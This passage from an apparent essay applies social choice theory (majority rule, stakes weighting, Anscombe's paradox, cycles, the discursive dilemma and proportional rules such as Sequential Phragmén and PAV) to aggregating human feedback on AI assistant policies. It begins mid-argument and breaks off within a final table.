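Miller looked for evidence of competence in surveys of American voters. In 1984, 55.7 per cent of 1,989 people placed the presidential candidate Walter Mondale to the left of Ronald Reagan, which Miller counts as correct, and 15.9 per cent placed them the other way round. The rest saw no difference or gave no answer. If half of them would have guessed correctly, overall competence would be about 70 per cent. Miller also simulated votes on particular issues, and the results differed little whether people voted on the issue directly or voted for the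 candidate they thought was closer to their own view.

This is good evidence that voters' errors about candidates mostly cancel out. It is weaker evidence that people's positions on the issues serve their interests, because the simulations take those positions as given. If bus passengers mistakenly oppose the driving charge, the simulations would still count a vote for a candidate who also opposes it as correct.

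### When the minority has more at stake

Now suppose everyone judges their own interest perfectly. A city of 100 residents votes on whether to allow night flights. Sixty would gain slightly from cheaper tickets, while 40 live under the flight path and would lose sleep. If each of the 60 gains 1 and each of the 40 loses 3, majority rule allows the flights at a net loss of 60. The gains and losses could be the same for an assistant that remembers personal details by default, if 60 users find this mildly convenient and 40 share a device with someone they need to keep secrets from.

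The Rae–Taylor argument does not address the problem because it gives a lost night's sleep and a cheaper ticket equal weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests. In the vote on flights, each resident under the flight path would get three votes and every other resident one, so the flights would lose by 120 to 60. If people vote for their interests, this weighting always selects the option with the larger total benefit, because each voter adds their own gain to one side or the other and the weighted lead is the difference between the totals.

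Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes in terms of a person's flourishing, so they do not propose extra votes for people who merely feel strongly. They also reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes. They accept equal votes in general elections, where they think citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Their preferred version also gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

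Equal votes often give the same result as adding up gains and losses. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato 2014) explains when they do. Each voter's gain from option A compared with B is a number, negative if the voter loses. A has the greater total benefit if the mean of these numbers is positive, and a majority prefers A if their median is positive. The two methods therefore agree whenever the mean and median have the same sign. They disagree about the night flights, where the median is +1 but the mean is −0.6.

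Majority rule must choose the option with the greater total benefit if the mean gain is more than one standard deviation from zero, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. In this example the standard deviation is 1.96, which is too large to guarantee agreement. Pivato also proves that the two methods almost certainly agree in a large population if voters' gains are independent draws from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, because its mean and median are equal.

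This is a reasonable model for mild and varied tastes, such as how long an assistant's replies should be. It does not fit the flights, where the losses fall heavily on a distinct group. If every resident had a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 3, a larger population would make the majority more likely to choose the worse option.

Defenders of majority rule can reply that people with more at stake are more likely to vote. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that when voting is voluntary and takes time or other resources, majority rule in large elections chooses the option with the greater total benefit. If a tenth of 60,000 travellers and three-tenths of 40,000 residents under the flight path voted, the flights would lose 12,000 to 6,000. A stricter threshold would overcorrect. Requiring one side to win two-thirds of the vote, for example, has the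 same effect as giving the other side's interests four times as much weight.

Turnout is a much weaker sign of how much people care when they cannot choose whether to vote, or when those with the most to lose find voting hardest. For example, night-shift workers might have a strong interest in limiting daytime flights so they can sleep, but little time to vote on them. A company that pays raters to judge every pair of replies cannot use turnout to tell how much each rater cares. An optional feedback button is better in this respect, though it also attracts people who simply enjoy giving feedback.

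If people are asked how much they care, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Pivato cites a result by Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger for voters who look alike in advance, with the same range of possible gains and losses. Among rules under which no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, rules of a majority type give the highest total benefit on average. Pivato attributes to Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim the result that if some voters can expect to have more at stake, the best rule gives them more weight. In *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, Azrieli measures how much benefit a group loses by using equal votes in such cases, as a fraction of what it could have expected from the best rule.

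The case for equal votes is therefore strong when nobody can tell beforehand who will care most, but weak for night flights, because the people who will care most live under the flight path and can be identified from a map.

Voters can also show how much they care by giving something up. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) mentions two schemes. Storable voting lets people save a vote for a later decision that matters more to them, and quadratic voting gives them a stock of credits to spend on votes. In both cases, a voter who exaggerates on one question has less influence over others.

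### Permanent minorities

Even when everyone has equal stakes, the same people may lose every time. In the earlier example of ten defaults for a shared assistant, majority rule gives the 60 all ten and the 40 none. If a regional council votes along linguistic lines, a minority could likewise lose every vote on schools, broadcasting and street names.

These people can take little comfort from the Rae–Taylor argument. If 101 people had independent, evenly divided preferences on ten matters, each would have about a 0.04 per cent chance of losing on all ten. A person who joins the group of 100 without knowing which side they will take has a 40 per cent chance of losing on all ten, and the members of the actual minority already know that they will lose.

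Majority rule produces the most wins in total, if a win means that one person gets their way on one matter. When the 60 decide all ten defaults, they have 600 wins between them. If the group gave four of the defaults to the 40, the 60 would have 360 wins and the 40 would have 160, for a total of 520. The economist McMurray describes favoring large groups over small ones as a utilitarian role that democracy can play when interests conflict. The objection to permanent minorities therefore has to be about how the wins are distributed.

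One way to express the objection is to say that a first win is worth more to a person than a tenth. Suppose a person's benefit is the square root of their number of wins. Ten wins for each of the 60 are then worth 60 × √10, or about 190. Six wins for each of the 60 and four for each of the 40 are worth 60 × √6 + 40 × √4, or about 227. On this measure, the group should share the defaults. Someone who values every win equally will disagree, and no fact about the votes can settle the disagreement.

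Defenders of majority rule often point out that majorities change over time and from issue to issue, so someone who loses on taxes may win on schools. This is a good defense where it is true, and past votes can show how often each group has lost. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also mention logrolling, in which groups trade support on different issues, and institutions such as judicial review and a second chamber. Logrolling does not help the 40 in the ten-defaults example, because the 60 can win everything without their votes and have no reason to trade.

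A decision is often better made by part of the group than by all of it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a person or community should decide any matter in which no one else has a stake, and they defend human rights and local government partly on these grounds. A linguistic minority could run its own theatres, much as users of an assistant can have personal settings. But a region may have only one tax rate, and people who share an assistant in a group conversation all see the same replies.

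Some shared decisions allow a compromise. The forum post *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* proposes that parliaments decide some matters by averaging, so that every member's vote affects the result. If 60 people want replies of 100 words and 40 want 300, a majority would choose 100 words, while the average is 180. But averaging rewards exaggeration, since the 40 could raise the result to 300 by asking for 600. When a series of decisions has only yes-or-no answers, proportional rules can instead give a minority the outcome it prefers on some of them.

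### Anscombe's paradox

Majority rule can also disappoint a majority, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Suppose five residents vote on whether their town should build a library, a swimming pool and a cycle lane.

| Voter | Library | Pool | Cycle lane | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
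| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

The town builds all three. Voters 3, 4 and 5 each lose on two of the three questions, so a majority of voters lose on a majority of the questions. If the residents cared equally about each project and the town then voted between building everything and building nothing, building nothing would win by 3 to 2.

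The same thing could happen if a developer polled users on each rule in a document about how its assistant should behave. Every rule might have majority support, yet most users might prefer a document with every rule reversed.

If all three projects matter equally, there is no obvious reason to regret the town's decision. Between them, the residents get their way nine times, compared with six if the town builds nothing. The vote between the two packages doesn't reflect this because it ignores how much each voter has at stake. Voters 1 and 2 prefer building everything by three questions each, while the others prefer building nothing by only one question each. Weighted by these stakes, building everything wins by 6 to 3. Brighouse and Fleurbaey likewise attribute related paradoxes to majorities with little at stake overruling minorities with more. Voters 3, 4 and 5 have a stronger complaint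 if each cares most about the two projects they opposed.

The paradox requires a good deal of disagreement. More than half of the voters have to lose on more than half of the questions, so more than a quarter of all individual votes must be on the losing side. In the example, 6 of the 15 votes are. The paradox therefore cannot occur if the majority averages at least three-quarters of the votes across the questions, a rule due to Carl Wagner. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) also reports a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41 per cent of the questions.

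A small change to the result is sometimes enough to win majority support. If the town builds the library and the pool but not the cycle lane, voters 1 to 4 each get their way on two of the three questions, and only voter 5 loses on all three. The total number of wins falls from nine to eight. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) studies how far a group must depart from its question-by-question majorities to avoid the paradox. Baharav and colleagues report that when all questions are equally important, there is always a package that agrees with those majorities on more than half of the questions and does not lose to its exact opposite. They also show that this guarantee fails if voters disagree about which questions matter most.

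A package that beats its opposite may still lose to some other package. With 30 yes-or-no rules, an AI developer would have more than a billion possible documents to compare. Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether any package is safe from defeat is co-NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They see this as an advantage because opponents of the chosen package may also find it hard to find one that would defeat it.

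### Majority cycles

With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose users are choosing whether an assistant should refuse questions about medication doses, answer them with warnings, or answer them plainly. One third of users rank the options in that order. Another third prefer warnings, then a plain answer, then refusal. The last third prefer a plain answer, then refusal, then warnings. Two thirds then prefer refusal to warnings, two thirds prefer warnings to a plain answer, and two thirds prefer a plain answer to refusal.

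Most users prefer one of the other two policies to whichever one the assistant follows. If the developer holds a vote between two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

Duncan Black showed that cycles do not arise when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Votes on a city's budget often fit this pattern, because few people who want high spending would prefer low spending to a moderate amount. In the example about doses, the pattern is broken by the last third of users, who consider warnings worse than either extreme.

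Weighting votes by stakes also removes cycles. Suppose each user gives their favourite option 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. The two-thirds who prefer refusal to warnings do so by one point each, while the other third prefer warnings by two points each. A vote weighted by these differences is a tie, and so are the other two comparisons. More generally, a weighted vote between two options favours the one with the higher total score, so if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

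If a group knows only the majorities, it can give priority to the larger ones, a principle that Nehring and Pivato (2013) defend in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*. Suppose that refusal beats warnings with 70 per cent of the vote, warnings beat a plain answer with 65 per cent, and a plain answer beats refusal with 52 per cent. The group sets aside the last result because it has the smallest majority, so refusal wins, even though 52 per cent of users would rather have a plain answer. In the original example, all three majorities are the same size, so the principle cannot choose between them.

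## Telling mistakes from differences in values

A single 60–40 vote cannot show whether the 40 per cent are mistaken or want something different. In Miller's formula, if a share m of the voters would choose option A when fully informed, and everyone has competence c, A's expected share of the vote is mc + (1 − m)(1 − c). This equals 0.6 if A is right for everyone and each voter recognises it 60 per cent of the time (m = 1, c = 0.6), if 60 per cent want A and nobody errs (m = 0.6, c = 1), or if 70 per cent want A and a quarter of votes are mistakes (m = 0.7, c = 0.75). Because there is only one equation for two unknowns, more ballots would make the estimate of A's share more precise but would not determine m and c.

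### What repeated questions add

Ten votes by the same people give more information than one vote. If each voter is independently right with probability 0.6 in each vote, a given voter's chance of choosing the correct option all ten times is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. If there are two fixed camps, 60 per cent of voters choose the leading option all ten times. The table gives the expected number of voters out of 100, assuming that the correct option leads.

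| Times a voter chose the leading option | Independent errors | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 40 |

Two questions are enough to estimate m and c if the leading option is right for the same people both times and errors are independent. The share of people who vote for that option twice is mc² + (1 − m)(1 − c)², which is 36 per cent if A is right for everyone, 41 per cent in the mixed case and 60 per cent with two camps. These calculations require a record of who gave each answer. Peters points out that proportional methods need the same kind of record.

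Shared misinformation also produces camps. Suppose the 100 people judge ten replies about bank charges, and every reply leaves out a charge that is also missing from the bank's summary. If 60 people check the full list of charges and 40 check only the summary, the 40 will be wrong all ten times, and their votes will look just as they would if their tastes differed from those of the 60.

Differences in taste can also look like random errors. If 60 per cent of users prefer the leading option on each of ten matters, and liking blunt criticism doesn't predict liking emojis, short answers or any of the others, only 0.6 per cent of users will hold all ten majority preferences. The tallies would match the "independent errors" column even though nobody had made a mistake.

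### Outside standards and second answers

The most direct evidence of a mistake comes from a standard of correctness that does not depend on the votes, such as the bank's full list of charges. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used safety experts' ratings of 350 chatbot conversations as the standard. A group of 123 people had also rated every conversation as safe or unsafe. The researchers fitted a short set of rules to each person's ratings and compared it with the rules that best fitted the experts' ratings.

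Some people rated a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. These ratings were mistakes, because the instructions were to rate only the chatbot's response. Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these responses safe, but the instructions did not cover them. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to ambiguity, but acknowledge that ambiguity is hard to separate from a difference in values because clarifying an instruction often requires a value judgment. The experts' ratings can therefore be used to identify people who misread the task, but not to prove that someone is wrong to dislike evasive answers.

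Asking the same person again shows whether an answer is stable. A voter who makes a fresh judgment each time, with a 0.6 chance of being right, gives the same answer twice 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone with either a firm preference or a firm false belief will nearly always repeat their answer, so asking again doesn't distinguish the two.

Ghafouri and colleagues found many unstable answers in existing data. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, raters scored the harmfulness of pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The two scores were within 15 points 71 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. The less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not cancel out. Ghafouri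 and colleagues warn that repeating questions cannot detect every misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be just as consistent as one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

An answer that changes when a question is repeated is not necessarily a mistake about facts. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts twice assessed descriptions of video written for blind audiences. Their two assessments agreed fairly well on whether the language was ungrammatical or awkward, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.04 on the more subjective question of whether a description lacked context. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. Their judgments that one reply was "slightly better"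 were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on judgments that one was "much better".

A second round is more informative if people also give reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used a task like Kohli's, in which people decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Annotators explained their labels and, at least a month later, judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. In the paper's examples, a label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation, and the remaining labels count as legitimate variation. This method finds slips that people recognise on reflection, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

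### New information and predictions

New information, such as the bank's full list of charges, should change the votes of most people who were mistaken. It can also change votes that seem to be about taste. A user who wants blunt criticism might switch sides after learning that it makes many beginners give up, which would show that the apparent preference depended partly on a factual belief.

A fair test needs a comparison group that votes again without new information, because some people would change their answers anyway. If each person judges afresh in each vote, with a 0.6 chance of being right, 48 per cent would change their answers. Researchers should also withhold the result of the first vote, since people may switch just to join the majority. If nobody changes their mind, the disagreement may be about values, or people may distrust the new information.

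*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides indirect evidence that missing information causes disagreement about AI replies. In its data, doctors judged whether replies to health questions met particular criteria, and disagreed in 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases. For some of the questions, a separate panel had recorded whether any uncertainty came from missing or unclear information or from medicine itself. Doctors disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where information was missing or unclear, 13.4 per cent where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty.

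This suggests that doctors would agree more if the questions were better specified, but nobody tested this by supplying the missing details. The kind of uncertainty also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the effect may come from values, because doctors who know little about a patient can differ over how cautious a reply should be.

Another approach is to ask voters what they predict as well as what they want. If people on both sides of a vote expect a policy to have the same effects, they probably disagree about values. If they expect different effects, part of the disagreement is factual, and later events may show who was right.

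Raters may not answer separate questions independently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. They scored the likelihood of harm separately from its severity, but the two scores correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were relying on an overall impression of risk.

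Predictions about other people's votes can also help tell mistakes from differences in values. Suppose 60 people approve the savings-account reply and expect only 10 per cent of the group to object. The other 40 have seen the full list and object, but they know most people read only the summary, so they expect 20 per cent to object. The average prediction is 14 per cent, yet 40 per cent object. An answer that is much more common than people expect may come from voters who know something the others do not. This is only a hint, because people can also underestimate how many others share a taste.

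### Noise or information

Treating disagreement among raters as noise works well when they make independent mistakes. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, doctors' general strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, which is evidence against a simple division into strict and lenient doctors. But 81.8 per cent of the variation remained after accounting for the doctor and the criterion. Some of that could be day-to-day inconsistency, and some could be stable views about particular kinds of case. The two cannot be told apart in these data because no doctor judged the same case twice.

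The psychiatrists' disagreement was much more systematic. They differed most over whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5 on this point. A second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

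A compromise score of 3 would match neither standard. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable, but here the stated standards fit the scores. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but their scores show that averaging can hide information contained in disagreement between trained experts.

### Splitting a policy: the medical disclaimer

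The psychiatrists' dispute bears on many assistants' current policy of answering medical questions without a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI*, found disclaimers in 26.3 per cent of language models' answers in 2022 and 0.97 per cent in 2025.

Whether an assistant should include a disclaimer is partly a factual question. Suppose users ask it what to take for heartburn. For every 1,000 users, let a be the number who see a doctor they need to see because of the disclaimer, and b the number it discourages from taking a remedy that would have helped. Let w be how many times as much a needed visit matters as a missed remedy. Evidence can in principle establish a and b, but w is a value judgment. Someone who cares only about these effects should want the disclaimer if wa is greater than b.

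| Voter | a | b | w | wa | Wants a disclaimer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 50 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Ben | 5 | 50 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Chloe | 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 | No |

Ben and Chloe vote the same way for different reasons. If a trial showed that *a* was 5, Chloe would change sides and the disclaimer would win by 2 to 1. Ben already accepts that figure and would still object.

Existing studies do not give a good estimate of a. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 imaginary exchanges with a medical chatbot. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89 per cent when the reply had a disclaimer, and from about 41 to 88 per cent when it did not. The replies also differed in accuracy and tone, so this comparison does not isolate the disclaimer's effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers alone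 did little to reduce trust in advice. A better test would randomly add a disclaimer to otherwise identical answers and record who saw a doctor.

Such a trial might narrow the psychiatrists' disagreement, which Jafari and colleagues call irreducible. The stricter psychiatrist argued that an assistant cannot know how isolated users are or whom they can consult, and that both affect the risk. This argument would be weaker if the trial showed that disclaimers don't change what users do. But someone who believes that an assistant should state its limits whatever the effect would have no reason to change their mind.

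Facts and values cannot always be separated completely. Deciding who "needs" to see a doctor, for example, requires judging how much risk is acceptable. Voters may also misreport their factual beliefs to get the policy they want. Still, separating facts from values shows which part of a dispute a trial could resolve and which part requires a fair way to combine people's preferences.

### The discursive dilemma

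Voting on the parts of a policy can give the opposite answer to voting on the whole. Suppose 100 voters agree that an assistant should drop its disclaimers if and only if two conditions hold. The factual condition is that disclaimers do not make users safer, and the evaluative condition is that an assistant has no duty to state its limits as an end in itself.

| Voters | Disclaimers do not make users safer | No duty to state limits | Drop disclaimers |
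|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | Yes | No | No |
| 40 | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 60–40 | Yes, 60–40 | No, 80–20 |

In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each condition and derives its decision from the results, so the assistant drops its disclaimers. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the policy, and the assistant keeps its disclaimers. According to Mongin (2018), the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager first described this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to groups of any kind, under the name "discursive dilemma".

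In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List sets out the political case for each procedure. Voting on the premises gives the group public reasons for its decision, which people can challenge, and keeps the decision consistent with those reasons. Voting only on the conclusion lets people agree on what to do without agreeing why. In one of List's examples, every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, but some have religious reasons, others economic or scientific ones, and no single reason has majority support. If the members voted on each reason and protected the habitat only if one of them passed, they would reject a policy they all support.

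When every part has a correct answer, the jury theorem can help compare the procedures. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. They prove that voting on the premises is more likely to produce the right decision for the right reasons. If right decisions reached for the wrong reasons also count, voting on the conclusion can do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates deserve tenure.

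Suppose that a candidate has an even chance of meeting each of the two requirements for tenure, independently, and that each voter judges each requirement correctly with probability 0.6. With three voters, the conclusion-based procedure gives the right decision about 73 per cent of the time and the premise-based procedure 71 per cent. With 101 voters, the conclusion-based procedure is right 75 per cent of the time and the premise-based procedure 98 per cent. On average, only 36 per cent of voters recognise both strengths of a deserving candidate, so a large department that votes on the conclusion rejects nearly everyone. Rejecting every candidate would be right 75 per cent of the time, because only a quarter deserve tenure, so the small committee's 73 per cent is a poor argument for voting on the conclusion.

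Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour voting on the premises when the reasons matter as well as the decision, but note that it is not always easy to put into practice.

In the disclaimer example, where only one condition is factual, the group could settle that condition first, announce the result, and then vote on the policy. If a trial convinces everyone that disclaimers do not make users safer, the 40 who believed otherwise will join the 20 who already wanted to drop them. The policy then passes by 60 to 40, the same result as voting on the parts. If the trial shows that disclaimers do make users safer, all 100 will want to keep them.

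If both of a policy's conditions are evaluative, the voters could still divide in the original way, because no trial would change their answers. Voting on the conditions separately would then impose a policy that 80 of the 100 oppose, without making an accurate decision more likely. The group might accept this if it needs a consistent set of published principles. Otherwise, it has good reason to vote on the policy as a whole.

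## Proportional rules and what they guarantee

Many parliaments give each party a share of the seats close to its share of the vote, but exactly proportional shares are rarely whole numbers of seats. Three parties with 26, 15 and 12 per cent of the vote formed Germany's government after the 2021 election. If they had divided ten posts in proportion to those votes, they would have been due 4.9, 2.8 and 2.3 posts. Rounding down fills only eight of the ten. The D'Hondt method, which many countries use for parliamentary seats, fills posts one at a time and gives each to the party that would then have the most votes per post. It would have given the three parties 5, 3 and 2 posts.

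In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) suggest that coalition partners could divide their policy decisions in a similar way. Only one option can win each decision, but each partner can win some of the decisions. Another of their examples is a university department that hires one person a year. If a fifth of its members work on one topic and vote for candidates in that field, the department should hire at least one such candidate every five years.

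Decisions are harder to divide proportionally than seats because voters are not already grouped into parties. People who agree on one question may disagree on the next, and some options please several groups. Voters therefore cast approval ballots, marking every option they find acceptable, and a proportional rule has to be fair to any group whose members agree. Peters traces rules for such ballots to the 1890s, when Edvard Phragmén and Thorvald Thiele developed them for elections.

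### Four guarantees

Suppose n voters make T decisions, one in each round. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one common option. If a group contains a share α of the voters and agrees in a share β of the rounds, it is entitled to

⌊αβT⌋ decisions,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example of ten defaults for a shared assistant, the 40 agree on everything, so they are entitled to 0.4 × 1 × 10 = 4 decisions. If they agreed on only five of the defaults, they would be entitled to 2.

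Researchers use two main standards to judge whether a group has received its entitlement. Proportional justified representation (PJR) counts every decision that at least one member of the group approves. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one member approve as many decisions as the group is entitled to. Each standard has a weak form that protects only groups whose members agree in every round (β = 1).

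| Guarantee | Groups it protects | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR | Those that agree in every round | At least ⌊αT⌋ decisions that some member approves |
| PJR | Those that agree in a share β of rounds | At least ⌊αβT⌋ decisions that some member approves |
| Weak EJR | Those that agree in every round | A member who approves at least ⌊αT⌋ decisions |
| EJR | Those that agree in a share β of rounds | A member who approves at least ⌊αβT⌋ decisions |

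Any set of decisions that satisfies EJR also satisfies PJR, and each guarantee implies its weak form. Decisions from any round can count towards a group's entitlement, including rounds in which its members disagree.

EJR is stronger than PJR because PJR allows different members of a group to be satisfied at different times. Suppose four friends eat out eight times. Two of them always accept pizza. One of these two also likes sushi, and the other also likes curry. The pair makes up half of the friends, so they are entitled to four meals. If the friends have sushi twice, curry twice, and food that only the other two like on the remaining evenings, PJR is satisfied for the pair, but each of them has enjoyed only two meals. Four evenings of pizza would have given each of them four meals they liked, which is enough for EJR.

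Ideally, every member of a group would receive the group's full entitlement, but no rule can always achieve this, as AIhub's research summary *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) notes. For example, suppose six people make two decisions, each time choosing among A, B, C and D, and each person approves a different pair of options. Each option is then approved by three people, who make up half the voters and are therefore entitled to one decision. But if the six choose A and B, the person who approves only C and D gets nothing, and any other choice also leaves someone with nothing.

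Without the factor β, a third of the voters would be entitled to one decision in three even if they agreed in only one round. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) shows why no rule can guarantee this. In its example, six people make three decisions. In the first round, every pair shares an option that nobody else approves. In the other two rounds, everyone wants something different. The first decision can satisfy two people and each of the others can satisfy one, so at least two people get nothing. Those two are a third of the voters and agreed in the first round, so the guarantee fails. Under PJR and EJR, their entitlement is 1/3 × 1/3 × 3, or one third of a decision, which rounds down to zero.

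Chandak and colleagues prove that even a slightly stronger guarantee than PJR can be impossible to meet. PJR entitles a group to ℓ decisions if its members agree in k rounds and the group has at least ℓn/k members. If the required size were lowered to (ℓ − ε)n/k, for any fixed ε above zero, then in some cases no set of decisions would satisfy every group's claim.

### Sequential Phragmén: sharing out a load

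Sequential Phragmén gives priority to voters who have won little so far. Every decision creates one unit of "load", which falls on voters who approve the winning option. Everyone starts with a load of zero. If voter i has load xᵢ, the score of an option c is

s(c) = min (1 + Σ xᵢ) / |S|,

where S can be any set of voters who approve c, the sum runs over that set, and |S| is its size. Chandak and colleagues compare this to pouring a unit of water over columns whose heights are the supporters' existing loads. The score is the height of the water's surface. Voters whose columns already stand above the water receive no more load. The option with the lowest score wins, and the loads of the voters under water rise to that level.

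In the example of ten defaults, an option that the 60 want would raise their loads to 1/60 in the first round, while one that the 40 want would raise theirs to 1/40, so the 60 win. In the second round the loads would be 2/60 and 1/40, so the 40 win. In the third they would be 2/60 and 2/40, so the 60 win again. If ties go to the larger group, the 40 win rounds 2, 5, 7 and 10.

### The Method of Equal Shares: spending a budget

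The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a budget of 1 and sets the price of each decision at n/T, so that the voters can just afford all T decisions between them. Only people who approve an option pay for it. They split the price equally, except that anyone who cannot afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. An option's cost per supporter is the smallest ρ for which

Σ min(bᵢ, ρ) ≥ n/T,

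where bᵢ is voter i's remaining budget and the sum runs over everyone who approves the option. The option with the smallest ρ wins.

For the 100 people and ten defaults, each decision costs 10. The 60 can buy one for 1/6 each, while the 40 would have to pay 1/4 each. The 60 therefore win the first six rounds and run out of money. The 40 still have their full budgets and buy the last four decisions.

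### Proportional Approval Voting: counting later wins for less

Proportional Approval Voting, or PAV, scores each possible set of decisions as a whole. A voter who approves U of the decisions in a set adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/U to its score, so the voter's first approved decision adds 1 and the tenth adds only 0.1. PAV selects the set with the highest total score.

Giving the 60 a sixth win, instead of giving the 40 a fifth, adds 60 × 1/6 = 10 to the score and subtracts 40 × 1/5 = 8. Giving the 60 a seventh adds 60 × 1/7, or about 8.6, but subtracts 40 × 1/4 = 10. The best division is therefore six wins for the 60 and four for the 40, which scores about 230. Giving all ten to the 60 scores about 176.

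Many other formulas value early wins more than later ones without being proportional. For example, if a person's benefit were the square root of their number of wins, the best division would be seven and three. Chandak and colleagues cite a proof that only the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … makes a rule of this additive kind proportional.

### The result for the 60 and the 40

| Rule | Decisions for the 60 | Decisions for the 40 | Rounds the 40 win | Average approvals per person |
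|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 | 0 | None | 6.0 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 6 | 4 | 2, 5, 7 and 10 | 5.2 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 6 | 4 | 7 to 10 | 5.2 |
| PAV | 6 | 4 | Any four | 5.2 |

The fall from 6.0 to 5.2 is the earlier drop from 600 wins to 520, divided among 100 people.

The order matters if the series might end early. Under the Method of Equal Shares, the 40 would have won nothing if the developer had cancelled the last four votes. Sequential Phragmén does not use the number of rounds, so its guarantee applies after every round. After five rounds, for instance, the 40 have won two.

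All three rules treat the ten defaults as equally important, so the 40 may win on matters they care little about. The rules also assume that the decisions are independent, although a preference for short answers could depend on whether the assistant writes in lists.

### Why Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR

Chandak and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the 40 had won only three of the ten decisions. Their total load would then be at most 3, so an option they all approve could have won any round with a score of at most (3 + 1)/40 = 0.1. Since the option with the lowest score wins, no winning option could have scored above 0.1, and none of the 60 could have a load above 0.1. Together the 60 could carry at most 6 units, but the seven decisions they won created 7 units.

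The general proof has the same structure. Take a group of s voters that agrees in k rounds and is entitled to ℓ decisions, so that s ≥ ℓn/k. If it received fewer than ℓ, its total load would be at most ℓ − 1, and its shared option would always have a score of at most ℓ/s. In the rounds where the group agreed but none of its members approved the winner, the load fell entirely on the other n − s voters. They could have taken on at most

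(n − s) × ℓ/s = nℓ/s − ℓ ≤ k − ℓ

units in those rounds. But there were at least k − ℓ + 1 such rounds, each of which created a unit of load.

### Which rule meets which guarantee

The three rules need different amounts of information. Sequential Phragmén is an online rule, so it uses only past and present ballots. The Method of Equal Shares is semi-online because it also needs the number of rounds in advance. PAV is offline and needs every ballot before it can settle any decision.

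| Rule | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén (online) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares (semi-online) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
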